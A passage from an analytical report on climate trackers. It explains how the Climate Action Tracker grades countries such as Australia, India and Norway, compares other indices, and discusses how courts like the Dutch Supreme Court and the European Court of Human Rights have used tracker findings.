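The overlap in people is just as close. Louise Jeffery of NewClimate Institute co-led a chapter of UNEP's 2026 report and was lead author of the 2018 review that compared methods for projecting warming from pledges. Joeri Rogelj, who helped develop UNEP's earlier extension method, was a lead author of another chapter of the 2026 report.

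Some of the outside reaction to UNEP's report came from people connected to it. ABC News presented Bill Hare of Climate Analytics as a scientist who had no part in the report and considered it sound. He did not help write it, but his organization co-runs the CAT, whose data the report used. Carbon Brief, which covers UNEP's findings in detail, disclosed in 2025 that its deputy editor was an observer on the report's steering committee.

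None of this suggests that the figures are wrong. Few people have the skills to convert some 200 governments' promises into temperatures, and having each team assemble its own data on every country would be wasteful. The main finding, that the 2030 and 2035 targets would lead to well over 2°C of warming, would still hold if any shared source contained a fairly large error. Claims about a tenth of a degree would not, so for those the two trackers are closer to one source than two.

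From 2025 to 2026, projected warming fell by 0.1°C in the CAT's scenario with binding long-term targets but rose by 0.2°C in UNEP's scenario with all net-zero targets. Much of this difference comes from timing, because the CAT had removed the US targets a year earlier. A year's trend can therefore depend heavily on when analysts stop counting a pledge.

### Discounting promises by credibility

A scenario that assumes all long-term net-zero promises will be kept is optimistic, because a prime minister who promises net zero by 2060 will not be in office then to be held accountable.

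The CAT already applies a simple filter when it separates submitted and binding long-term targets from those that have only been announced. It also stopped counting US targets because the country withdrew from the treaty. But formal status is an imperfect test, because a government can abandon its climate policies long before it withdraws, or without ever withdrawing.

Rogelj and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023). They asked whether a net-zero target was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for reaching it and whether current policies would reduce emissions over the following decade. They rated about nine in ten targets as low confidence. They then projected warming at different confidence thresholds, counting only the targets that met each one.

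We can estimate the effect of such a discount from the CAT's 2026 figures. Projected warming is 2.6°C without any long-term targets and 1.9°C with all of them, a difference of 0.7°C. Since warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, delivering half of the promised cuts would lead to about 2.25°C. Delivering a fifth would lead to nearly 2.5°C, less than 0.2°C below the projection without the targets.

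Critics can fairly object that judging credibility brings in the analysts' political opinions. Laws are stronger in some countries than in others, and a parliament can repeal one after an election. A country with no climate law but a fast-growing solar industry may cut its emissions faster than one with a strong law and a hostile government. But counting every promise in full is also a judgement, and a much less plausible one. Rogelj and colleagues' third test is the hardest to dismiss, because analysts can check it against projected emissions. If a government promises net zero by 2050 but its policies would let emissions rise until 2035, it is leaving nearly all the cuts to later governments.

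If a tracker published only a figure discounted for promises that governments may not keep, readers couldn't see what those promises could achieve. Publishing the undiscounted figure as well shows how much of the hoped-for improvement depends on trusting governments to follow through.

### The fall since 2015

Defenders of the Paris Agreement often cite the long-term fall in the CAT's projection of warming under current policies, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2025. Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute concluded from it that the treaty works. The 2026 projection is 2.7°C, which makes the fall since 2015 0.9°C.

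UNEP describes the starting point as "just below 4C", in Carbon Brief's wording. The CAT's median of 3.6°C is similar, because it converts to a 66% level of about 3.9°C. By the same lines, a fall of 0.9°C in the median corresponds to emitting roughly 1,900 GtCO2e less over the century, or more than 30 years of emissions at today's level.

The fall from 3.6°C to 2.7°C is unlikely to come from changes in method alone, since the technical changes the trackers reported in 2025 each shifted their estimates by only about 0.1°C. But ten years of smaller revisions can add up, and the CAT has also replaced the scenario database that determines its projections after 2035, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The CAT team would have to run the policies of 2015 through its present method to find out how much of the fall is real.

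The treaty's contribution to the real part is even harder to estimate. Höhne argues that Paris led to investment, innovation and reforms that would not have happened without it. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than experts expected at the time, according to IIASA, and the treaty may have helped by persuading companies that demand would last. But governments had subsidized wind and solar power before 2015, and falling prices would have attracted buyers anyway. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, which supports part of Höhne's argument, though many of those policies might exist without the treaty.

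The timing of the fall in projected warming doesn't show whether the treaty or cheap technology caused it. The CAT's projection was down to 2.7°C in 2021 and has stayed within 0.1°C of that since. If the treaty caused the early fall, its influence seems to have weakened just as the second round of pledges was due. The projection should have kept falling if cheap technology was the cause, because renewables have continued to grow at a record pace. The CAT says rising energy demand and new fossil fuel infrastructure have cancelled out the gains.

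Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the 25 years before the treaty. According to Desdemona Despair's reprint of UNEP's summary, 63 countries cut their emissions over that decade by a combined 1.8 GtCO2e, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 GtCO2e. The improvement of almost a degree in projected warming therefore comes mostly from analysts expecting lower future emissions, and governments could still undo it by reversing their policies.

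## How the Climate Action Tracker grades a single country

The Climate Action Tracker (CAT) grades countries individually because a projection of global warming does not show which governments are responsible for it. The five grades are "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible", "Almost sufficient", "Insufficient", "Highly insufficient" and "Critically insufficient". The team follows published rules, so a reader can check most grades by hand and work out what would change them.

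### What the team grades

According to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021), a country's rating has up to four components. The first, policies, is the team's estimate of the country's 2030 emissions under the measures its government has adopted. The domestic target is what the government has pledged to do on its own territory. Poorer countries often need outside money to cut emissions quickly, so for them the team instead grades the conditional pledge, which it calls the internationally supported target. The fair share target is what a government has promised to do with its own resources, at home or abroad. The team also grades developed countries on climate finance, the money they give poorer countries to help them cut emissions.

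The team can grade one pledge in two of these categories. Australia has a single target for 2030, so the team grades it as both the domestic target and the fair share target. If a country has no unconditional pledge, the team uses its policies in place of the fair share target. When a government pledges a range, such as 40–42%, the team usually grades the weaker end, because the government has committed to no more than that. Policy projections are usually ranges too, but the team uses the middle of those because they reflect uncertainty about the future.

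Finance is harder to grade than emissions, because nobody can say reliably how many tonnes of emissions a grant will prevent. The team looks at how much a country gives compared with its obligations, whether the amount is growing, what the government has promised and whether it still funds fossil fuel projects abroad. The current amount counts most. It excludes private money and any project whose main aim is not the climate. Experts disagree about whether loans should count, so the team calculates one figure with only grants and debt relief and another that also includes cheap loans, then uses the midpoint. This matters for Germany and Japan, which provide much of their support as loans. In 2021 the team did not grade South Korea or Singapore on finance, although both appeared able to help other countries under its own fairness measure.

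The tracker assesses net-zero targets separately and does not count them towards the overall rating, because its team considers efforts up to 2030 decisive. The rating also leaves out forests and other land.

### The two yardsticks

The team compares a country's policies and targets with two benchmarks. The modelled domestic pathway shows what the country would emit if the world met a temperature limit at the lowest total cost. The fair share is the effort the country owes under principles of equity. For most rich countries the fair share is stricter, and the team expects them to make up the difference by paying for cuts in other countries. The modelled pathway requires larger cuts from most poor countries than their fair share does, so they have a claim to outside support.

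In 2021, the team built the domestic pathways from scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C. It removed those that relied on very large amounts of tree planting or bioenergy with carbon capture. The scenarios divide the world into five regions, so the team split each region's emissions among its countries. For agriculture, it kept each country's share at its 2015 level. For energy, industry and waste, it assumed that emissions per unit of GDP would gradually converge to the same level across each region in 2100. It then grouped the scenarios by the warming they lead to and used the median pathway in each group as the threshold for that group's grade.

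The team estimates fair shares from what researchers have proposed. It started with more than 40 studies used in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, dropped the unsuitable ones, and added newer studies and its own calculations. The results fall into seven categories. One bases a country's effort on its past emissions, and another on its wealth or level of development. Two give everyone in the world equal emissions, either per year or added up over time. The other three combine principles: one joins responsibility with ability to pay and the right to develop, one equalises the cost of cutting emissions as a share of GDP, and one has countries take on stricter duties in stages.

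For each country, the team ranks all the results for 2030 from lowest to highest allowed emissions. Each category gets the same total weight, however many studies it contains. The team then cuts off 5% of the weight at each end to limit the influence of extreme studies. The remaining results form the country's fair share range.

### From a range to a temperature

The team divides each country's range into bands because the range alone doesn't show a government how much is enough. It picks a relative position, say a quarter of the way up from the strict end, and calculates what every country would emit at that position in its own range. It then adds up these emissions and estimates the warming they would cause.

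Suppose the world had only two countries, and the studies' ranges for 2030 emissions were 100–500 million tonnes for the rich one and 2,000–6,000 million tonnes for the poor one. If both were a quarter of the way up their ranges, they would emit 200 and 3,000 million tonnes, or 3,200 million in total. If both were halfway up, they would emit 300 and 4,000 million tonnes, or 4,300 million. If the lower total were just low enough to keep warming below 2°C and the higher one just low enough to keep it below 3°C, "Insufficient" would run from 200 to 300 million tonnes for the rich country and from 3,000 to 4,000 million tonnes for the poor one.

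This is what the team means by warming "if all countries followed" a country's approach. It imagines every government choosing the same relative position in its own range, which is very different from every government making the same percentage cut. For the domestic pathways, it imagines every country on its own part of a least-cost world path with that much warming. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology*, a later overview with the same title, gives these bands:

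| Grade for a policy or target | Warming if all countries followed the same approach |
|---|---|
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

The limits of 2, 3 and 4°C each mean a two-thirds chance of staying below that temperature. The 2021 document is inconsistent about the top grade. One passage requires a two-thirds chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, and two others require a 50% chance. The overall rating doesn't correspond to a temperature because it combines components that the team measured in different ways.

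An "Insufficient" target may well lie inside the country's fair share range, so a government can often find a published study that calls it fair. The team argues that warming would pass 2°C if every country set an equally lenient target. The bands are also wide enough that a government can make real improvements and still get the same grade, since "Insufficient" covers a whole degree of warming.

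### Combining the grades

The team grades policies against whichever yardstick is more favourable to the country, because it does not expect a government to do more than its fair share without support. It then combines the components by averaging. Numbering the categories from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst turns the rules into simple arithmetic:

targets = (domestic target + the better of fair share target and finance) ÷ 2

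overall = (policies + targets) ÷ 2

If the result falls between two categories, the country gets the worse one. The rating is the same whether the team rounds only at the end or also after combining the targets.

Policies make up half of the rating, and the two parts of the target make up a quarter each. The team says it gives the two yardsticks equal weight "as far as possible", but its rule for policies favours the yardstick that is easier for each country to meet. A rich country's policies and domestic target are both usually measured against the domestic pathways, so three-quarters of its rating depends on those pathways. For a poor country, three-quarters depends on the fair share.

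Ethiopia's rating shows how lenient this can be. In 2021 the team found that fairness placed no limit on the country's emissions, so its policies and unconditional pledge both got the top grade. Its conditional pledge was rated "Highly insufficient". Its two pledges averaged 2.5 and its overall score was 1.75, so Ethiopia was rated "Almost sufficient", although its emissions were set to keep rising.

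### Australia and India

The table applies the same arithmetic to three countries, using the grades on the CAT's country pages in November 2026.

| Component | Australia | India | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Insufficient (3) | Insufficient (3) | Almost sufficient (2) |
| Domestic or internationally supported target | Insufficient (3) | Highly insufficient (4) | 1.5°C compatible (1) |
| Fair share target | Insufficient (3) | Insufficient (3) | Insufficient (3) |
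| Climate finance | Critically insufficient (5) | Not applicable | Insufficient (3) |
| Targets combined | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Result before rounding | 3 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Overall rating | Insufficient | Highly insufficient | Almost sufficient |

Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC*, its assessment of Australia's latest pledge, measures emissions cuts against 2005 levels, excluding land use. Current policies would cut emissions by 23% by 2030, and Australia's 2030 target would cut them by 25%. The 1.5°C domestic pathway requires a 43% cut, and Australia's fair share is 55%. Australia should make up the 12-point difference between the pathway and its fair share by paying for cuts abroad.

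Climate Action Tracker's *Australia* gives the country the lowest possible mark for climate finance, but this does not affect its overall rating because the team counts only the better of finance and the fair share target. Top marks for finance would not improve the rating either. The targets would then average 2, and averaging that with the policies score of 3 would give 2.5, which the team would round to "Insufficient". The overall rating therefore gives Australia no incentive to spend anything on climate finance.

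The rating also excludes Australia's 2035 pledge, which may be its most important recent promise. The pledged cut amounts to 47–56% without land use, much closer to the domestic pathway's 58%. But the team rates 2030 targets, and Australia did not change its own. All its rated grades are the same as in Climate Action Tracker's *Australia* (2024). Withholding credit for the 2035 pledge may be fair, because current policies would achieve only a 29% cut by then. But as 2030 approaches, a rating based on that year becomes less useful to a government that still has time to change its plans.

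India's rating depends on which benchmark its pledges are compared with. Climate Action Tracker's *India* estimates that the country's unconditional pledge would lead to emissions of 4.8 GtCO2e in 2030 and its conditional pledge to 4.7–4.8 GtCO2e. Despite these nearly identical levels, the tracker rates the unconditional pledge "Insufficient" and the conditional one "Highly insufficient". It compares the unconditional pledge with India's fair share, which leaves room for a poorer country to develop, and the conditional pledge with the domestic pathway, which doesn't.

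India needs to do little to meet either pledge. Climate Action Tracker's *India* (2026) projects emissions of 4.5–4.6 Gt under current policies, which is below both targets. The conditional pledge is to make half of the country's power capacity non-fossil by 2030, and India reached that in July 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* for India. Capacity also overstates how much renewables contribute to India's electricity supply, since renewables including large dams make up about half of capacity but produce only about 26% of electricity.

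A stronger target can raise a country's grade even if it requires no new action. India's first unconditional pledge allowed emissions of 5.7–5.8 Gt, and its 2022 update lowered that to 4.8 Gt. The pledge's rating against India's fair share rose from "Highly insufficient" to "Insufficient", although the team concluded that India would beat the new target with its existing efforts. The policies component limits how much such a target can raise the overall rating, because it makes up half of that rating and depends on projected emissions.

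India's result of 3.25 is closer to "Insufficient" than to "Highly insufficient", and two of its three grades are "Insufficient". It gets the lower rating only because the team rounds down, reasoning that countries need to act in all areas. India's overall rating could rise one category if any one of its three grades did. Improving the conditional pledge would commit India to nothing unless other countries paid, but it would still be useful because donors could see from a detailed pledge what their money could achieve.

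Australia and India have the same grades for their policies and fair share targets. India's lower overall rating comes entirely from its conditional pledge, which the Climate Action Tracker grades one category below Australia's domestic target. That pledge describes what India would do with other countries' help, so the lower rating does not show that India is doing less than Australia with its own resources.

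### Norway and the emissions it exports

Norway has one of the CAT's better ratings, but the rating doesn't count emissions from the oil and gas it exports. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Norway*, fully electric cars made up 98% of new sales in November 2025, and almost all the country's electricity is renewable. Its 2030 target matches the 1.5°C domestic pathway. But burning its exported oil and gas causes more than ten times its domestic emissions. The government has refused to consider a phase-out and has allowed further exploration in the Barents Sea.

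None of this affects the rating, because the team counts emissions in the country that burns the fuel. One passage on the page cites the exports as the reason for an overall rating of "Insufficient", but this must be a mistake, since the team's rules and the rest of the page give "Almost sufficient".

The rule makes sense because the world total would be too high if Germany burned Norwegian gas and both countries counted the emissions. But the team could avoid double counting and still judge Norway's decisions, for example by grading new drilling licences separately. Its climate finance assessment already counts support for fossil fuels abroad against a country. A public Norwegian loan for a foreign gas field could therefore affect Norway's assessment, while opening a new field at home affects it only through the emissions from drilling.

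Apart from the issue of exports, Norway's good rating has another weakness, which is that it depends on the rule that lets each country use the more favourable yardstick for policies. Norway's policies would lead to emissions of 37 million tonnes in 2030, about 50% more than the 24.5 million its target allows. The target is already "Insufficient" against the fair share, so the policies would be "Insufficient" at best. If the team graded the policies against the fair share, Norway's result would be at least 2.5 and its overall rating would fall to "Insufficient".

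### How the method changed

When the CAT began in 2009, its team graded only targets, and only against a fair share. The team also used different categories then. In 2015, for example, Norway fell from "sufficient" to "medium" (NewsInEnglish.no, *Norway falls in climate rankings*). The team revised the fair share method in 2017 and introduced the current system in September 2021.

By then, the team thought fairness alone was no longer an adequate guide. Many studies implied that some countries could fairly go on emitting at high levels, but the remaining carbon budget had become too small for that. The team added the domestic pathways to show how fast each country needs to cut emissions, whoever pays. It also began to grade policies and finance, and to require more than the even chance of staying below each temperature that earlier fair share bands had accepted.

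The new method helped some governments that had done well at home. Climate Action Tracker's *Norway*, its page on the country's targets, rates the pledges of 2016 and 2020 "Insufficient" overall. Norway strengthened its target in 2022, but its fair share grade is still "Insufficient", which would also be its overall rating today under the rules used before 2021.

The Climate Action Tracker has moved to looser, "Paris-aligned" global pathways, but by the end of November 2026 it had not applied them to its country ratings. India's page still used the 1.5°C benchmark and the same warming bands. Australia's benchmarks had barely changed since the Climate Action Tracker's *1.5°C-compatible climate action and targets* (2025), in which the country's domestic pathway required a 41% cut by 2030. The figure is now 43%, whereas the looser pathways would probably have required a smaller cut than before.

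For now, the CAT therefore measures the world against one benchmark and countries against another. If it changes the country thresholds to match the global benchmark, some countries near a grade boundary could move up a grade without cutting emissions. The team could prevent confusion by recalculating the old grades with the new thresholds. It already keeps dated versions of each country's assessment online, and those for Climate Action Tracker's *India* go back to June 2011.

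### Value choices in the fair share range

A fair share grade can look like a measurement even though it depends on a moral choice. The CAT's team tries to avoid taking sides by including many viewpoints, but it still has to decide how to group and weight them. Weighting the seven categories equally doesn't weight each principle equally, because ability to pay plays a part in at least three categories, while past emissions are the sole basis of one and part of another. Merging two categories or splitting one would change the ranges.

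The studies also come from a fairly small group of researchers. The 2021 list includes 23 studies and tools that the team used in full or in part. Michel den Elzen, Niklas Höhne or both wrote at least seven of them, and Höhne's NewClimate Institute co-runs the CAT. The team publishes the list and its reasons for excluding other studies, so critics can at least examine the selection.

The 1.5°C threshold lies close to the strict end of every country's range, which creates a less visible problem. For Australia, the strictest studies are probably those based on past emissions or wealth, while for India they are more likely those based on the cost of cutting emissions. The team may therefore be holding each country to whichever principle requires the most of it, instead of holding them all to the same one. Letting each government choose its own principle would be worse, because the shares would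 then add up to far more than the world can emit. Using the same relative position for all countries at least means that each is asked to give up a similar part of what it could claim.

Other groups have reached very different figures. For 2035, the CAT puts Australia's fair share at a 74% cut from 2005. Climate Action Network's *NDC 3.0 Analysis briefs* (2025) puts it at 120–156%. A cut of more than 100% means Australia would have to eliminate its own emissions and also pay for large reductions elsewhere. The Climate Council, an Australian campaign group, divides the remaining carbon budget equally per person. It concludes that Australia should cut emissions by 75% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2035 for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.9°C. The CAT requires a smaller cut by 2030, 55%, for the stricter limit of 1.5°C.

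Campaign groups have reason to prefer strict figures, and the three may treat land differently, but the spread in their figures is too wide to be merely technical. The 25% cut in Australia's 2030 target falls far short of all these figures. The dispute matters more for a country near the boundary between two grades, where an equally respectable choice of studies could change the grade. The CAT could show which grades are sensitive to that choice by publishing how often each one changes when it leaves out a category of studies.

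### Do least-cost pathways favour rich countries?

A least-cost model places emissions cuts where they are cheapest, regardless of who caused the problem. The CAT's method of dividing regional emissions further favors countries that already emit a lot. For example, two economies of the same size in one region emitted 0.4 and 0.2 kg of CO2 per dollar in 2015. If both cut that figure by a constant percentage each year to reach the region's level of 0.01 kg in 2100, they would be allowed about 0.21 and 0.12 kg per dollar in 2030. The dirtier economy would have to cut somewhat faster, but could still emit nearly 80% more than the cleaner one.

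The team concedes part of this objection in its 2021 document. The models rely heavily on forests and other land outside today's rich countries to absorb carbon, and they keep fossil fuels in use well after countries could have phased them out. The team therefore believes rich countries could reach net zero sooner than in the models. It treats the domestic pathway as "a floor, not a ceiling", as Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* for Norway puts it, and uses the fair share and finance grades to show what else a rich country owes.

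That answer is reasonable for anyone who reads all the components. It works less well for the overall rating, where fair share and finance together count for only a quarter. Norway is again the clearest example, since neither its fair share grade nor its finance grade is better than "Insufficient". A stricter method would cap a rich country's overall rating one category above its fair share grade. Norway would keep its rating, but a rich country with a "Highly insufficient" fair share grade could no longer reach "Almost sufficient" through strong policies and targets at home. The team already requires top marks on international support for the top rating, so the cap would extend a principle it accepts.

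### Leaving out forests

The CAT's team excludes land use because forests are an unstable carbon store and because it wants to keep the focus on fossil fuels and industry. Without land use, for example, Australia's 2030 target is a 25% cut, short of the 43% that the 1.5°C domestic pathway requires. The official target includes land use and is exactly 43%, so the government could appear to be doing enough.

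The CAT's figures imply that Australian land emitted about 75 million tonnes in 2005 and would absorb about 50 million in 2030. That change accounts for about half of the pledged reduction. The CAT also says that the government has revised its land data many times since 2018, and that these revisions have hidden the lack of progress in the rest of the economy. If the CAT graded the official figure, Australia could improve its rating by recalculating how much carbon its forests absorb.

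The exclusion is harder to defend for countries where people clear forests on a large scale. The CAT reports that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 31% in 2024, but such a fall does not count towards Brazil's rating. The CAT also does not evaluate India's pledge to store an extra 2.5–3 Gt of CO2 in forests and other trees. It flags countries where land use matters a lot and hopes to assess land policies in more detail later. A separate grade for deforestation would solve most of the problem, because it would give governments credit for protecting forests without letting them offset coal emissions with trees.

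### How other assessments compare

PBL's June 2026 estimate of a global cut of 8–12% by 2035 supports the CAT's general verdict that governments have pledged too little. But a global total does not determine how to grade one country, and assessors often disagree about individual countries.

The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI) ranks 63 countries and the EU. According to the CCPI, greenhouse gas emissions make up 40% of the score, and renewable energy, energy use and climate policy make up 20% each. About 80% of the assessment uses quantitative data. *Climate Change Performance Index 2026* (Burck, Uhlich and colleagues) describes the benchmark as a pathway well below 2°C, which is less strict than the Climate Action Tracker's 1.5°C.

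A ranking always has a best performer, even if no country is doing enough. The CCPI's publishers therefore leave the top three places empty. NewClimate Institute's *Climate ranking shows progress, but the US and other Petrostates are resisting* reports that Denmark was the best performer in the 2026 edition but ranked only fourth. The CAT does not need to reserve empty places, because it can rate countries without putting any in its top category.

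The two assessments put the same countries in a different order. The CAT rates Norway highest of the three in the table, then Australia, then India. The CCPI ranks Norway 13th (CCPI, *Norway*), India 28th (Basu, 2026, *COP31*) and Australia 56th, with a "very low" rating (CCPI country page for Australia). Much of the difference probably comes from what they measure. The CCPI gives credit for low energy use and low current emissions, which helps a country where people still consume little. The CAT assesses whether policies and 2030 targets are strong enough, and it marks India down for a weak conditional pledge.

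A country's rank can also fall because other countries improve, which may explain part of India's drop from 23rd to 28th between the 2026 and 2027 editions. A CAT grade changes only if the country's own policies, pledges or finance change, or if the team revises its data or method.

The CAT and the CCPI are less independent than their different results suggest. NewClimate Institute helps to publish both, and Höhne co-wrote the CCPI's method. The CCPI leaves more room for judgement because national experts contribute to it. Chandra Bhushan, who heads the Indian think tank iFOREST, called its criteria "very subjective" and said that nobody could tell the reasons for a score, according to Mongabay India's *India slips to 23rd place in the global climate performance index* (2025). That criticism applies more to the CAT's fair share ranges, which a reader cannot rebuild without the data from every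 study, than to its combining rules, which reproduce all the overall ratings worked out above.

Investors have their own assessments. TPI Centre's *State of the Sovereign Transition 2026* (2026) covers 85 countries, about twice as many as the CAT, and added a below-2°C benchmark this year. The London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, converts a country's pledges directly into a temperature. According to the Indian institute IMPRI, the group puts India's new targets at 1.7°C. The CAT associates India's 2030 targets with 2–3°C when it compares them with India's fair share, and with 3–4°C when it compares them with the least-cost pathway, which India could follow only with other countries' help. IMPRI says the CAT's "Highly insufficient" grade is for India's fair share, but that grade is for the least-cost pathway, and India's fair share grade is one category better.

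## What authority the trackers gained with courts, governments and negotiators

Trackers cannot compel governments to act, so their influence depends on how judges, negotiators and ministers use their findings. These officials often cite trackers' figures, for example to show that the world is emitting too much, but they can do so and still judge each country by some other standard. In the best-known climate cases and UN decisions, none of them has deferred to a tracker's verdict, as a judge would by ruling that a state broke the law because the Climate Action Tracker (CAT) rated its target "Insufficient".

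### The Emissions Gap Report in the Urgenda case

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government for cutting emissions too slowly and won in three successive courts. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had planned on 20%, as part of an EU-wide target, and argued that it could catch up later.

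The judges relied partly on UNEP's reports to reject that plan. They used the 2013 edition's finding that countries' pledges were falling short for the third year in a row, and its warning that later cuts would be harder, costlier and riskier. They also used the 2017 edition's finding that warming would be extremely unlikely to stay below 2°C if the gap were still open in 2030. The government accepted that delay makes the eventual cuts steeper, but it never explained how it would make up the lost time.

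The 25% figure came from a 2007 IPCC scenario in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020, giving the world a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C. Governments endorsed that range at successive climate conferences, and the Netherlands aimed for 30% until 2011. The range was not legally binding, but the judges held that agreement on it was broad enough to establish the minimum cut the Netherlands had to make. They added that courts should draw such conclusions only in clear-cut cases, and the order required only the bottom of the range.

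Even so, the trackers are connected to that number through Niklas Höhne. He and Michel den Elzen compiled the IPCC's range from 16 studies, published between 2001 and 2006, of how countries could share the effort fairly. Two years after compiling it, Höhne helped to found the CAT, whose fair share ratings build on the same approach. The Dutch courts therefore relied on a range drawn from fairness studies, but only after the IPCC had published it and governments had repeatedly accepted it.

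The 25% figure was also out of date by 2019. The CAT's calculations from that September implied that a 25% cut was closer to a 3°C path than to a 2°C one, so a judge who deferred to the CAT would have ordered a considerably larger cut. The Supreme Court held the state to a standard the state had once accepted, which was easier to defend in law but weaker as climate policy.

Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists the court order as implemented in its case summary, *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*.

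### Switzerland's fair share in Strasbourg

KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, relied on a tracker more directly. It argued before the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), that weak climate policy exposed its members to dangerous heatwaves. The applicants cited the CAT's finding that warming would reach up to 3°C if all countries followed Switzerland's approach, and its "insufficient" ratings for the country's fair share target and climate finance. The CAT estimated that Switzerland's fair share was a cut of 160% to more than 200% from 1990 emissions levels by 2030. The government had promised at least 50%, some of it through projects abroad.

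The Swiss government replied that studies of this kind rested on subjective hypotheses. The judges declined to settle this dispute because they could decide the case without doing so. They relied mainly on the IPCC for their own account of the science.

The judges still ruled against Switzerland, because the country had missed its own target for 2020, its law set no targets for 2025 to 2030, and it had never worked out how much it could still emit. They said a government should have a date for carbon neutrality and a remaining carbon budget or an equivalent figure. It should also set interim targets, show that it is meeting them, keep them up to date and act in good time. A government can fail this test without anyone deciding what its fair share is. The judges also held that the Paris temperature goal alone cannot be used to measure one country's compliance, since each state has to define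 its own path.

The closest the judges came to a fair share was an estimate from the association, which started from the IPCC's global budget for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C and gave everyone in the world an equal part. Switzerland has about 0.11% of the world's people:

Swiss budget from 2020 = 400 GtCO2 × 0.0011 = 0.44 GtCO2

At the planned pace of cuts, Switzerland would use up that budget by around 2034. The judges recounted this estimate and its implication that Swiss plans exceeded even an equal share per person. They did not dispute the estimate, but they did not order Switzerland to adopt the figure. A court would likely find it attractive because anyone with a population table can check it, while the CAT's figure depends on dozens of studies and a procedure for combining them.

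On the same day, the Court dismissed *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young people from Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others. They too had relied on the CAT's fair share ratings. The judges did not examine the ratings because they found that the applicants were not under the jurisdiction of the other 32 states and should have taken their complaint against Portugal to the Portuguese courts first.

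The argument about Switzerland's fair share then moved to the Committee of Ministers, where governments supervise how states carry out the Court's judgments. In August 2024 the Swiss government said it already met the climate requirements of the ruling, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. KlimaSeniorinnen (2025) disagreed, because the country still had no timetable based on a fair carbon budget for 1.5°C. The NGO Coalition's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Rule 9.2 Submission* (2025) gave the Committee estimates of such a budget.

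Legal scholars disagree about whether the budget required by the ruling must be fair. Bluwstein (2026) argues that Switzerland has already emitted more than its fair share, so it can't meaningfully carry out the judgment, and that the judges avoided the question of whether it may buy carbon offsets or remove CO2 from the air. The CAT's figure of 160–200% would be similarly hard to carry out. If the Court had adopted it in 2024, Switzerland would have had six years to eliminate its emissions and pay for cuts elsewhere equal to another 60–100% of its 1990 emissions. It's hard to imagine the Court ordering that, even though it may be fair.

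### The standard from the International Court of Justice

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously found that governments do not have complete freedom over what they put in their NDCs. Each party must exercise due diligence, which means making a serious effort with the means it has, and its pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. Together, the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which the judges treated as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal. Countries with greater responsibility and resources must do more.

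The opinion is not binding and sets no numerical target for any country, but it weakens the argument that a pledge is purely a government's own business. The treaty's parties appointed nobody to rule on pledges, and the opinion implies that ordinary courts may do so when a case comes before them.

The trackers have strong evidence on the collective part of this standard. UNEP's projection of 2.6°C under the pledges leaves little doubt that together they are not capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. But the projection doesn't show which governments are responsible, so any of them can blame the others. A claimant needs a way to link the collective failure to one country's pledge. The CAT's country ratings offer one, so the opinion has probably made them more useful as evidence, provided they hold up under cross-examination.

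### Could a fair share range settle a state's legal duty?

A court that quantifies a state's duty has to decide which temperature limit to use and with what probability it should be met, how much the world may still emit within that limit, and how to divide that amount among countries. The CAT's fair share range mostly addresses the last question. It is a "meta-equity assessment", which summarizes many studies of fairness instead of applying a single theory.

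There is a good case for courts to use the national emissions limits from the Climate Action Tracker (CAT). A judge who uses them doesn't have to choose between principles of fairness such as equal emissions per person and responsibility for past emissions. The CAT draws on more than 40 studies, many of them newer than the 16 studies behind the Dutch target. And because the national limits add up to a global total, a country that keeps to its limit isn't relying on others to do more.

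The trouble starts with the arithmetic. In 2019 the CAT did not explain exactly how it turned a country's range into a limit, but its published data for 2020 fit a simple formula:

limit for 2°C = highest estimate − (highest estimate − lowest estimate) ÷ 3

For 1.5°C, the fraction was 57% of the range instead of a third. Only the highest and lowest estimates count. If 38 studies agree closely and two allow far higher emissions, those two move the limit and the other 38 make no difference. The team therefore removed extreme results first, and for the EU this mattered a great deal:

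| Extreme results removed | EU limit for 2°C in 2020 (million tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|
| None | 4,254 |
| Only the highest, 6,141 | 3,051 |
| Only the lowest, 482 | 4,672 |
| Three extremes, as the CAT did | 3,425 |

The limit can differ by half depending on which studies the team excludes. Removing extremes was sensible, but a government's lawyer would ask why the team excluded these three studies.

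Taking the median of all the studies would avoid the problem with extremes, but because several of the categories overlap, the median would lean towards whichever view of fairness researchers have written about most. The CAT's 2021 method trims every country's range by the same rule, which addresses the complaint about picking outliers by hand. The limits still depend on the two ends of the trimmed range.

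A second weakness is in the studies themselves. A country's emissions limit should be stricter for 1.5°C than for 2°C, but in the CAT's data for 2030, the most lenient 1.5°C estimate was below the most lenient 2°C estimate for only 18 of 33 countries. Most studies cover only one of the two temperatures, and they use different emissions data that their authors have never updated. A court that wants the best available science would have reason to worry about this.

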